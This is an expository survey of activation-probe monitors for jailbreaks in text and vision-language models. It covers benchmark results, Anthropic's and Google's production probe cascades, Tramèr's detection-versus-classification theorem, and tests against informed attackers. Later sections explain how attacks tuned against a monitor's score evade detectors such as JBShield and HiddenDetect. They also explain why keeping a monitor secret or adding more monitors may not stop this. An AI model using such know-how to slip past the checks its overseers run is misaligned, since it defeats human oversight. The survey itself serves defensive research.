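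The contrastive-scoring researchers investigated the same concern with FLAVA, a general-purpose encoder for images and text that has no safety training and no connection to the protected model. They trained a simple anomaly detector only on benign MM-Vet2 inputs, then tested it on more of these and on three sets of attacks. The detector's AUROC was 0.977 with FLAVA's vectors and 0.994 with LLaVA's hidden states. Because a detector can score 0.977 without access to the model under attack, a near-perfect score on such a test is weak evidence that the model's activations contain a special sign of danger.

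On the researchers' more varied test, classifiers that used FLAVA scored at most 0.62, while the contrastive detectors stayed above 0.96 at their best layers. This is better evidence for monitoring activations. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* calls access to the model's internals essential, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the CLIP-based filter's score of 0.915 on the same test. The benign and malicious images also still came from separate sources. All the benign ones were from VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people, and the malicious ones were FigStep pictures or Qi and colleagues' adversarial images. Only the text sets contained both harmless and harmful examples in a similar style.

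A stricter test would use the same photographs with and without tuned pixels, and pair each version with both harmless and harmful questions. This would also separate the effect of the image from the effect of the request, which these studies combine. In Liang and colleagues' tests, Qi and colleagues' images came with harmful requests in plain text, so a monitor could catch those inputs from the request alone, as a text filter might. The high scores still show that the image didn't erase the traces of the request from the activations, but not that a monitor would detect the adversarial hotel photograph, where the user's request is harmless.

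### Thresholds that do not carry over

A deployed monitor needs a threshold, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that an operator can choose the right one in advance. The contrastive-scoring researchers set theirs using held-out training data. On the test set, the two versions of their detector flagged between 10 and 25 per cent of benign inputs, depending on the model and layer, despite AUROCs of 0.96 or more. They suggest that an operator could set a stricter threshold using a separate validation set.

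Azov and colleagues chose thresholds for SALLIE that flagged at most 0.1 per cent of benign inputs in a validation set of more than 15,000. On the test set, SALLIE on Phi-3.5 flagged 11 per cent of benign images, more than a hundred times the intended rate. On Gemma-3 it flagged no benign images but missed 29 per cent of the image attacks, including all 140 from one set of prompt injections. The Phi-3.5 version caught all 140.

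They also tested which settings carry over between models. With shared settings, SALLIE's F1 on images was 0.50 for Phi-3.5 and 0.68 for Gemma-4, which they had not used to choose those settings. Adjusting only the threshold raised these scores to 0.99 and 0.98, but Gemma-3 stayed at 0.71 and SmolVLM2 fell from 0.43 to 0.37. An operator therefore can't tell without testing whether a new threshold is enough or whether the layers and other settings also need to change.

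HiddenDetect has a similar problem. For Qwen2.5-VL, Liang and colleagues used layer 24 alone, while the contrastive-scoring researchers used layers 22 to 26. HiddenDetect's average AUROC on that model was 0.68 with SEED-Bench as the benign set and 0.82 with MM-Vet2, even though MM-Vet2 was harder for most other detectors.

SmolVLM2's poor results may mean that monitors rely on distinctions that safety training creates, and so work worse on models with little of it. Azov and colleagues raise this possibility but note that SmolVLM2 also differs from the other models in size, design and training data. Most of the models in these studies have between two and eight billion parameters, and all of them are open, so the results are a weak guide to how well monitors would work on a much larger commercial model. Such a model could have clearer internal signs of harm, but also far more varied harmless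 traffic.

### Nobody tuned pixels against the detectors

In the main experiments, no attacker tried to lower the detector's score. The contrastive detectors and Learning to Detect were tested on images with pixels tuned only to make the protected model misbehave. HiddenDetect's original tests and SALLIE's main tests used no images with tuned pixels, and relied mostly on harmful text or pictures of such text.

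This gap affects the strongest result most. Liang and colleagues found that attacked inputs had lower harm probabilities across the layers than plain harmful requests, but much higher ones than safe inputs. They suggest that the attacks were optimised to change the final output, not to remove the traces in the intermediate layers. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to remove those traces by adding its reconstruction error to the loss, because the probes and autoencoder are both differentiable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't anticipate adaptive attacks that manipulate the internal representations.

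## Activation probes in Anthropic's and Google's safeguards

Researchers tested the detectors in the previous section offline, on open models. A company that runs a commercial model also has to pay for every check, and even a low false-positive rate will block many honest users. In January 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, each published a paper on using activation probes at commercial scale. Both companies compared probes with a separate language model that reads the conversation, and both got their best results by using the two together. Both papers tested only text attacks.

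### Reusing the model's own computation

In 2025, Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers, language models trained to detect requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The training examples come from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what Claude may and may not discuss. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent but raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent.

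Some of that computation is duplicated, because a separate classifier has to process a conversation that Claude has already processed. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether a detector could reuse Claude's activations instead (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). They trained several detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons.

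Their simplest probe averages the activations over all the tokens in a prompt. This works badly on long prompts, where a few harmful tokens barely change the average. A second version scores each token separately and keeps a moving average:

EMA_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 EMA_(t−1)

where s_t is the probability of harm at token t. The prompt's score is the highest value that the moving average reaches.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and the probe gives a raw score of 4 to ten harmful tokens in a row and −4 to all the others. The average raw score over the whole prompt is −3.92, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability of 2 per cent. The moving average reaches 98 per cent by the tenth harmful token.

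The moving-average probe did better than a separate classifier that used 2 per cent as much compute as the protected model, but worse than one that used 9 per cent. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier worked about as well as a separate classifier that used 25 per cent as much compute as the model.

A third probe read the activations at a question, added to the end of the prompt, that asked whether the prompt contained harmful biological information. It matched the moving-average probe but needed more compute. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) later found that such a suffix consistently improves probes on benchmarks they weren't trained on, even if the suffix doesn't name the kind of harm.

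About 2,500 of the harmful test prompts came from people who had attacked other classifiers and knew nothing about these probes. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

### Judging the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier system, which used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, such as functions scattered through a program, and asked Claude to put them together. Others asked Claude to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The answer classifier didn't have the prompt, so it couldn't identify the chemicals.

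These attacks also made Claude less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one attack and to 49 per cent with another.

Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and then judges the answer as Claude writes it, in the context of the whole conversation. The exchange classifier used 50 per cent more compute than the old pair.

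To reduce the compute needed, the researchers built a two-stage cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, which made up about 10 per cent of traffic, to a larger classifier. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one. On average, the cascade therefore uses 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43, of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on every exchange. The first stage accounts for 77 per cent of the cascade's compute.

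Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because the second stage can correct them, but an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

### A probe that reads every layer

Since most of the cascade's cost came from the first stage, the group replaced it with a probe. The probe joins the activations from all of Claude's layers at token t into one long vector ψ_t and computes

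z_t = W · ψ_t + b

where W and b are learned and z_t, the score before the sigmoid function, is known as a logit.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge each token as it arrives. A harmful exchange may start with a polite greeting, and ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of greetings. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They averaged the logits over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger the probe, and they gave each position in the text a weight in the training loss:

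w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s), summed over all positions s

where z̄_t is the averaged logit. Three positions with averaged logits of −3, 0 and 3 get weights of about 0.002, 0.05 and 0.95. Training therefore concentrates on the passage that looks most harmful and mostly ignores the greeting. In a harmless exchange, the same weights heavily penalise a confident false alarm.

A probe like this takes very little compute. On the open model Gemma 3 27B, it would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

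### Detectors that make different mistakes

The group compared detectors on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which people tried to get CBRN information from a model. They set each detector to refuse 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs that they used to represent ordinary traffic.

Attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4 per cent of the time, slightly more often than against an external classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but less often than against one about a third of the size. The probe also flagged harmless science questions more often.

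Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining the two external classifiers, probably because their errors are more independent than those of the two external classifiers. For example, an attack might get a logit of −2 from one external classifier and −1 from the other. The average, −1.5, falls below a threshold of 0, and the system misses the attack. If the probe gives the same attack a logit of 4, its average with the first classifier is 1, and the system catches the attack.

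The evidence for independent errors is a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two detectors order the attacks from least to most suspicious. The correlation between the probe and the Haiku classifier was lower than that between the two external classifiers. This doesn't prove that the benefit comes from reading activations, because the probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, presumably a larger model than either external classifier, and a separate classifier of that size might also make different mistakes. The group also chose the mixing weights using the test data, although equal weights did nearly as well.

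They then ran the external classifier only when the probe's score passed a threshold. On the stored attacks, the probe and external classifier together could beat the Haiku classifier with about a hundredth of the compute. The probe uses almost no compute, so the external classifier must have run on only about 1 per cent of traffic.

### Live traffic and live attackers

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the external classifier's at 0.45. Anthropic ran the system for a month in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without affecting users. Of all traffic, the probe escalated 5.5 per cent and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent.

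Red-teamers, whom Anthropic offered up to $35,000 to break the safeguards, then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system. The table compares the system with its predecessors. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Refusals in production |
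|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and external classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are much clearer than the gains in security. The probe cut the cascade's computation to about an eighth without an obvious loss of protection. Red-teamers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, but at the previous cascade's rate they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference is hardly evidence of an improvement. The new system refused 0.05 per cent of requests, which is slightly more than the two systems before it but far less than the 0.38 per cent that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025.

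No red-teamer found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Nobody found one for the previous cascade during its bounty programme either, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The evidence on independent errors and the hundredfold saving comes only from the stored attacks, which couldn't be adapted in response to the probe. The live red-teamers provided a stronger test because they could change their approach after each refusal, but they had only black-box access to the model. Anthropic argues that manipulating Claude's internal representations is "much harder" than fooling its final output, but no experiment in the paper tests this directly.

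### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because attackers and defenders often ask similar questions. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classify only the prompt.

The group tested several ways in which real use might differ from the training data, including long prompts, conversations that become harmful over several turns, and jailbreaks. Existing probes had the most trouble with long prompts. Training on long prompts raised the cost of training 22-fold, so the group trained mostly on short ones and then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request might appear between large blocks of harmless code.

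An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. With y_j as the activations at token j after a small network has processed them, and q and v as learned vectors, its score is

f = Σ exp(q · y_j)(v · y_j) / Σ exp(q · y_j), with both sums over all tokens j

Every extra token adds to the denominator, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can drown out a harmful request. The group's MultiMax probe takes the highest value of v · y_j anywhere in the prompt. Harmless tokens can't dilute this value, but each one is another chance for a false alarm. The rolling probe is a compromise that computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. All three designs add up several such scores, each with its own learned vectors. The researchers also searched through about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a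 program to improve it. The search produced a design similar to MultiMax.

The table gives error rates in per cent. The last column is a weighted average across all the tests, including some not shown. In this average, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Detector | Benign long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
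|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (average) | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Rolling probe | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 1.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
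| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

The best probes performed nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues write that one version of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models, but their table gives it a weighted error of 2.50 per cent, higher than Flash's 2.04 per cent.

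They also built a cascade that uses the probe for clear cases and a language model for the rest. The cascade had its lowest error when it sent about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash. A cheaper setting had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the margins of error overlap, so the cascade may only have matched Flash.

The table also suggests that the combination works because the two detectors tend to miss different attacks. Flash missed more than three times as many known jailbreaks as the rolling probe, while the rolling probe missed twice as many rewritten attacks as Flash. The group didn't measure how far the detectors' errors overlap, but the pattern fits Anthropic's finding, which involved a different model and a different kind of harm.

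### What remained weak

The rewritten attacks come from a test that Kramár and colleagues call adaptive red-teaming. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked each harmful request naturally into a story. The researchers checked that the model's answer was still harmful, so a rewrite that merely made the request innocent didn't count as a success.

Although the test is called adaptive, the attacking model rewrote each request only once. In an early version, it had ten turns and learned after each whether it had got past the monitor. This worked no better than ten separate first attempts, so the researchers dropped the extra turns. Even with one rewrite, the rolling probe missed 42 per cent of the attacks and Flash missed 21 per cent. A linear probe with a moving average missed only 14 per cent, but it also flagged 75 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The researchers acknowledge that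 their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Google has nevertheless put probes based on this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses. A developer with access to its own model's activations can use a probe to check everything with little compute, then send the doubtful cases to a separate classifier that has different strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic seems to have kept this arrangement. NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor, describes the cyber safeguards of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as a probe that screens all traffic and a language-model classifier that examines what the probe flags.

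### From text to images

Neither paper reports a test on images, whether photographs, pictures of text or optimised pixels, although Claude and Gemini both accept images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers attacks on the cyber safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute, bounty hunters and Anthropic's own staff. Neither that card nor Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a heading for an image test of the classifiers, though some of the testers may have used images.

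The compute savings should carry over to images, because a model computes activations for an image as it does for text, and reading them still takes little compute. Some protection against harmful answers should carry over too. If an image gets Claude to explain how to make a weapon, the explanation is still text, and both the probe and the exchange classifier check it as Claude writes it. Rando and colleagues trained circuit breakers only on text, and these stopped most image attacks on Chameleon. That result is encouraging, although Chameleon handles images in an unusual way.

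The error rates that Anthropic and Google measured can't be applied to images, because both companies set their thresholds without reporting any image data. The threshold that Azov and colleagues chose for one model produced over a hundred times the intended rate of false alarms on new images. A probe may also learn the wrong feature of a picture. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a probe trained to detect malicious instructions placed over screenshots. The probe gave scrambled text almost the same score as real attacks, so it was probably reacting to how the overlaid text looked rather than what it meant.

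The finding about independent errors may also not hold for images. The stored attacks were written by people and had to work through words, which both detectors process. An optimised image acts directly on the activations that the probe reads, but may have no effect on an external classifier with different weights. The external classifier could then be more reliable, at least when the user's request is openly harmful. Neither detector would be likely to catch the hotel photograph that leaks a bank account number, because Anthropic trained its system to detect weapons and Google trained its probes to detect cyberattacks.

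Only the developers can run the strictest version of the missing test, because tuning an image directly against Claude or Gemini requires the model's weights.

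## When the attacker knows the monitor

Liang and colleagues tested their monitor on attacks that were not designed to evade it. The main objection to monitoring concerns attackers who know about the monitor. The monitor's score depends on the model's activations, which depend on the pixels, so the score is also a function of the pixels, usually with its own gradient.

An attacker who ignores the monitor looks for an image x that gives a low loss L(x) within the perturbation budget. An attacker who knows about the monitor also needs

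s(x) ≤ τ

where s is the monitor's score and τ is the threshold for an alarm. A 224-by-224 image has 150,528 values to adjust. For changes small enough that both functions are nearly linear, one extra condition takes away one direction of movement and leaves 150,527. Even an image hijack that has to pass the monitor on 1,000 different prompts would face only 1,000 such conditions, less than 1 per cent of the number of values.

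This count leaves out the possibility that the two aims conflict. Suppose a model complies with harmful requests whenever some internal quantity r falls below 0, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever r is below 0.2. Then no image can make the model comply without raising the alarm, however many pixels it has. But if the monitor measures a different quantity that tends to fall along with r, some images may lower r without changing that quantity. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these two monitors, because the two quantities move together until someone tries to separate them.

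For text models, *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports that informed attackers could bypass a wide range of monitors. They used "obfuscated activations", which a monitor scores as harmless even though the model is behaving harmfully.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Researchers have studied the same problem for longer with image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors of adversarial images, and all ten failed against attackers who knew about them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a mathematical reason to expect such failures.

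Detection looks easier than classification because a detector only has to flag an altered photograph of a dog, while a classifier has to label it as a dog. Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input. Such a classifier is robust on a photograph x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either rejects that version or labels it correctly.

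His theorem starts from a detector that is robust at distance ε and builds a classifier, with no option to reject, that is at least as robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, use that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image. If there isn't one, guess.

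To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved the photograph x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search in step 2 can't come up empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other image x′ instead, but by the triangle inequality

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ lies in the region where the detector either rejects an image or labels it correctly. The detector accepted x′, so the label is correct. With ε at 8 levels, for instance, an attacker might move a pixel value from 120 to 124. The search covers 120 to 128, and never goes more than 8 levels from the original.

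Error-correcting codes follow the same rule, since a code that can detect up to a given number of errors can correct up to half as many. If a sender repeats each bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000, the receiver can detect one or two flipped bits but can correct only one.

Nobody could run Tramèr's classifier in practice, because at ε = 8/255 its search allows nine choices for each pixel value, or 9^150,528 images. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data, not computation, limits robust classifiers. He concedes that this isn't settled. If a lack of data is the limit, a very robust detector should be as surprising as a very robust classifier.

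This gives a way to check published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One detector's error rates implied a classifier that would be correct on at least 76 per cent of ImageNet photographs under attack at 5/255, while the best classifier in the comparison was correct on 30 per cent. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr couldn't apply the check to papers that gave only an AUROC, and most papers on vision-language monitors also report their main results as AUROCs.

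The "nearly" in the title refers to the unlimited computation and the factor of two. The factor of two is a real gain for the defender. One classifier was provably correct on 39 per cent of small photographs for perturbations of up to 4/255, while one detector was provably robust on 37 per cent for perturbations of up to 8/255.

### Where the theorem applies

The proof needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The largest change to any pixel value does, but the size of a patch doesn't if we define it as the width of the smallest square that contains every changed pixel. An attacker could put a 60-pixel patch in one corner of a 224-pixel picture, then another in the opposite corner. Each step has size 60, but the two together need a square 224 pixels wide, which is more than the 120 the inequality allows. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the patches that hijacked LLaVA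 or the Windows agents. It also doesn't cover an attacker with an unlimited budget, who could change the correct label by replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a bus.

Tramèr proved the result for classifiers, but the reasoning seems to extend to a model that writes text, as long as a good answer to a photograph stays good when the pixels change slightly. The hotel photograph that makes an assistant leak a bank account number meets this condition. The system has to accept the clean photograph and reject or withstand every altered version. By the same construction, a monitor that reliably caught such hijacks at 8/255 could be turned into a model that resisted them at 4/255, though the model would be too slow to use. Bailey and colleagues' leaked-context hijacks succeeded 80 per cent of the time at 4/255, so such a monitor would be a large advance.

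The theorem limits the monitor much less when the user's text is openly harmful. The system should stop that request whatever image comes with it, so the monitor doesn't have to distinguish a clean photograph from an altered one. The image can still affect the hidden states that an activation monitor reads, though it can't affect a text filter that never processes the pixels. But the evidence the activation monitor needs is in the text, which the image can't change.

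### Two monitors tested against informed attackers

Few developers of activation monitors have published tests in which the attacker knows the monitor. Two groups did so in 2026, both with text attacks.

JBShield is a detector that checks a text model's hidden states for signs of toxic content and signs of a jailbreak. Its developers had reported that an attack adapted to it never succeeded on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) gave a new attacker the model's weights, full knowledge of JBShield and up to 600 optimisation steps per request. In the strongest of their five main settings, 53.4 per cent of attacks got past the detector and produced a harmful answer. This percentage seems to cover only the 88 out of 100 requests for which the search produced a finished attack, which would mean that 47 of the 100 succeeded.

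Recalibrating JBShield did not stop the attack. With calibration sets of 10 to 50 examples, the attack succeeded between 43.6 and 64.1 per cent of the time, and larger sets did not consistently reduce its success rate.

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), takes 15 measurements from three layers and the last five tokens of the prompt. Each measurement is the cosine similarity between a hidden state and that layer's refusal direction, which comes from the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. RTV then compares the list of measurements, f, with the lists that harmless prompts usually produce:

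d₊(f) = √((f − μ₊)ᵀ Σ₊⁻¹ (f − μ₊))

Here μ₊ is the average list for harmless prompts and Σ₊ describes how the measurements vary together. For a single measurement with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value of 0.35 would be at distance 3. RTV computes a second distance, d₋, to harmful prompts in the same way, and flags the input if the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold.

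A plain harmful request gets through because it resembles other harmful requests, and RTV relies on the model to refuse it. RTV flags inputs that resemble neither group, so it needs no jailbreak examples for calibration.

RTV caught all 164 attacks made against JBShield at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, and 81 per cent of them at a rate of 1 per cent. The test had only 200 ordinary prompts, so the lower rate is based on about two false positives. At the 5 per cent rate, RTV caught only 58 per cent of the attacks from PAIR, a method in which a language model writes fluent jailbreaks.

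Derya and Sunar then gave an attacker full knowledge of RTV, including its threshold. With the same limit of 600 steps, the better of two attacks succeeded on 7 per cent of requests. It took 515 steps on average, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, built a monitor called MTK that tracks a prompt through every layer. It keeps a bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, it sorts the bank by distance from the new prompt's hidden state, nearest first, and records the average position of the ten nearest benign prompts. With invented figures, a harmless prompt might have average positions of 6, 7 and 6 at three layers, while a jailbreak might have 40, 90 and 12. An anomaly detector trained only on benign prompts then checks whether the sequence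 is unusual.

The attacker had the model's weights, full access to the detector and 1,000 rounds of optimisation. The tests also included attacks on four older detectors, including HiddenDetect, using methods adapted to each. All figures in the table are percentages for attackers who knew the monitor.

| Monitor and model | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged | Attack both jailbreaks and escapes |
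|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield, Llama-3-8B | about 0 | – | 53 |
| RTV, Llama-3-8B | 93 | 5 | 7 |
| HiddenDetect, Llama-2-7B | 4 | 9 | 78 |
| HiddenDetect, Vicuna-7B | 0 | 5 | 90 |
| MTK, Llama-2-7B | 76 | 5 | 17 |
| MTK, Vicuna-7B | 85 | 4 | 13 |

The 93 per cent for RTV follows from the paper's statement that every attack that escaped also jailbroke the model. For MTK and HiddenDetect, Zhang and colleagues calculated the last column instead of counting the attacks that did both. They multiplied the share of attacks that jailbroke the model by the share that the monitor missed. For MTK on Llama-2, this is 0.72 × 0.24, or 17 per cent. The calculation appears to assume that attacks that escape are as likely as the others to jailbreak the model. Without that assumption, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 24 per cent.

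The results show that activation monitors can differ greatly in how well they withstand informed attackers, and that some make the attack much harder. They don't establish how much harder, because the designers of RTV and MTK also designed the attacks on them. One image detector still caught 60 per cent of adversarial images in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, and it took a better attack to break it. Tramèr found a more extreme case. The developers of a detector for altered handwritten digits reported that it missed at most 5 per cent of adaptive attacks, but those attacks were allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. A competent attacker could therefore simply have turned one digit into another.

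### Would pixels make the attack easier?

The attacks on RTV and MTK had to search over discrete tokens. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that such text searches could miss most of the solutions known to exist. The 7 per cent success rate against RTV may therefore reflect the limits of the search as much as the strength of the monitor.

Derya and Sunar offer a different explanation. The attack could jailbreak the model about 95 per cent of the time, but they argue that suppressing a refusal pushes the 15 measurements away from the values that harmless prompts produce, so the attacker's two aims conflict. Their own data only partly support this. The attacks on JBShield produced measurements between those of harmful and harmless prompts, which suggests that suppressing a refusal can move the measurements at least part of the way towards harmless values. If so, a better search might bring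 them closer.

An attacker who knows the monitor could probably search for a way past it more effectively with pixels than with text. The attack has to jailbreak the model and evade the monitor, which is a stricter target than a jailbreak alone, and images had their greatest advantage over text when the target was strict. On LLaVA, images at 8/255 did only slightly better than 32 tokens of text at jailbreaking the model, but far better at making it output an exact string.

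Circuit breakers held up well in their developers' tests, but Derya and Sunar cite later work by Schwinn and Geisler in which an attacker who could set the input embeddings directly succeeded every time on both published models. Embeddings can take any value, so this attacker could search smoothly, as an attacker can with an image. Derya and Sunar leave to future work whether RTV would resist such an attacker.

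An attacker who controls only an image has less freedom than one who controls the embeddings directly, because the attack has to pass through the image encoder and often stay within a perturbation budget. When the image comes before the user's text, it can affect the last five tokens, which RTV reads, only through attention.

The one direct comparison of pixel and text attacks on the same safety model used Llama Guard 3 Vision, which is a separate classifier and not an activation monitor. When it judged prompts, Chi and colleagues fooled it about as often with pixel changes as with optimised text. When it judged responses, optimised text in the prompt raised the share of harmful conversations it passed as safe from 16 to 30 per cent. Pixel changes at 8/255 had produced a similar increase on a different set. Pixels had no clear advantage in this comparison, but the attacker had to fool only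 the classifier.

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on images, but only on three fixed collections of jailbreaks. Its average AUROC was 0.940 on LLaVA-1.6 and 0.924 on Qwen-VL. HiddenDetect scored nearly as high on the same LLaVA test, at 0.928, yet on text it had failed almost completely against attackers who knew about it. Good results on a fixed set of images are therefore a poor guide to which monitor would work against such attackers.

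### What the second condition costs the attacker

Defenders can reply that an attack that has to both make the model comply and avoid detection will be worse at each. Zhang and colleagues' results support this for text. They tried three versions of the attack on MTK and varied how much weight each gave to avoiding detection. In one version, raising the weight from lowest to highest cut the detection rate from 80 to 29 per cent, but also cut the share of requests the model complied with from 62 to 21 per cent. In another, compliance fell to 5 per cent or less once the weight passed a fairly low level. In the third, the model complied with at least 54 per cent of requests at every weight, but MTK always caught at least 71 per cent of the attacks.

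The best measurements on images come from Carlini and Wagner's work on classifiers. They measured extra distortion, which is how much further the attacker had to move the image from the original to fool the classifier and the detector together. The last column shows how well attackers did when they knew how the detector worked but did not have its weights or all of its training data.

| Detector | Extra distortion with full knowledge | Result without the detector's weights |
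|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained to label attacks as a separate class | 10% | 98% success |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers | 34% | 84% success, or 98% with more distortion |
| Test of how typical the last hidden layer's values are | 86% | Success with no further distortion |

The extra distortion mattered only for the last of these, where people could begin to notice changes to the handwritten digits. For the detector that read inner layers, distortion rose by 34 per cent, but the images were still indistinguishable from the originals. That detector is the closest of the three to a modern activation monitor, but its attacker needed only one wrong label. A jailbreak has to produce a whole harmful answer, so an attacker facing a monitor that reads activations throughout the answer has many more conditions to meet.

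### Keeping the monitor secret

The poor transfer of jailbreak images between models does not show that keeping a monitor's weights secret will stop an attacker who has the protected model's weights. Images seem to transfer poorly because different models arrange their activations differently, but a secret probe reads the same activations that the attacker can inspect. Two probes trained on similar data from the same layer may well respond to the same features. Carlini and Wagner's result for the detector that read inner layers fits this. Their attacker knew the classifier but not the detector, and still succeeded at least 84 per cent of the time.

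Secrecy should help more when the model's weights are private too, because the attacker then has to guess both how the model will respond and what the monitor will read. Neither 2026 study tested this, since their attackers always had full access.

Theory gives some support for keeping part of a defence secret. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), the defender publishes a model and a rule for flagging inputs but keeps private a string that the rule uses. The paper proves that for some tasks with many valid answers, a defender who does extra computation after receiving the input can withstand attacks that would defeat any fixed published model of limited size. By contrast, every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all weaker defenders or a defence that withstands all weaker attackers, where the weaker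 side has roughly the square root of the stronger side's computing resources.

Gluch and colleagues' result shows that Tramèr's barrier for classifiers doesn't necessarily apply to models that generate text. But they constructed their tasks for the proof and relied on strong cryptographic assumptions, so a secret monitor might still fail to protect a vision-language model.

### Adding and retraining monitors

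An operator can run several monitors that work in different ways. If two monitors each miss 20 per cent of attacks and their errors are independent, only 4 per cent of attacks get past both. Anthropic found this kind of benefit in tests on stored text attacks, but an informed attacker can search for one input that evades both monitors, and the errors are then no longer independent. Schaeffer and colleagues' images jailbroke eight models at once, which suggests that a single image can meet many conditions at once.

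A second monitor should help most when the attacker has little control over its input. When Chi and colleagues let the attacker add optimised text to the response as well as the prompt, Llama Guard 3 Vision classified 75 per cent of harmful conversations as safe, compared with 30 per cent when the attacker could change only the prompt. They consider the stronger attack much harder in practice, because the attacker would have to make the protected model write that text. An attacker would therefore face different obstacles in evading an output classifier and an activation monitor, but Chi and colleagues didn't test the two together.

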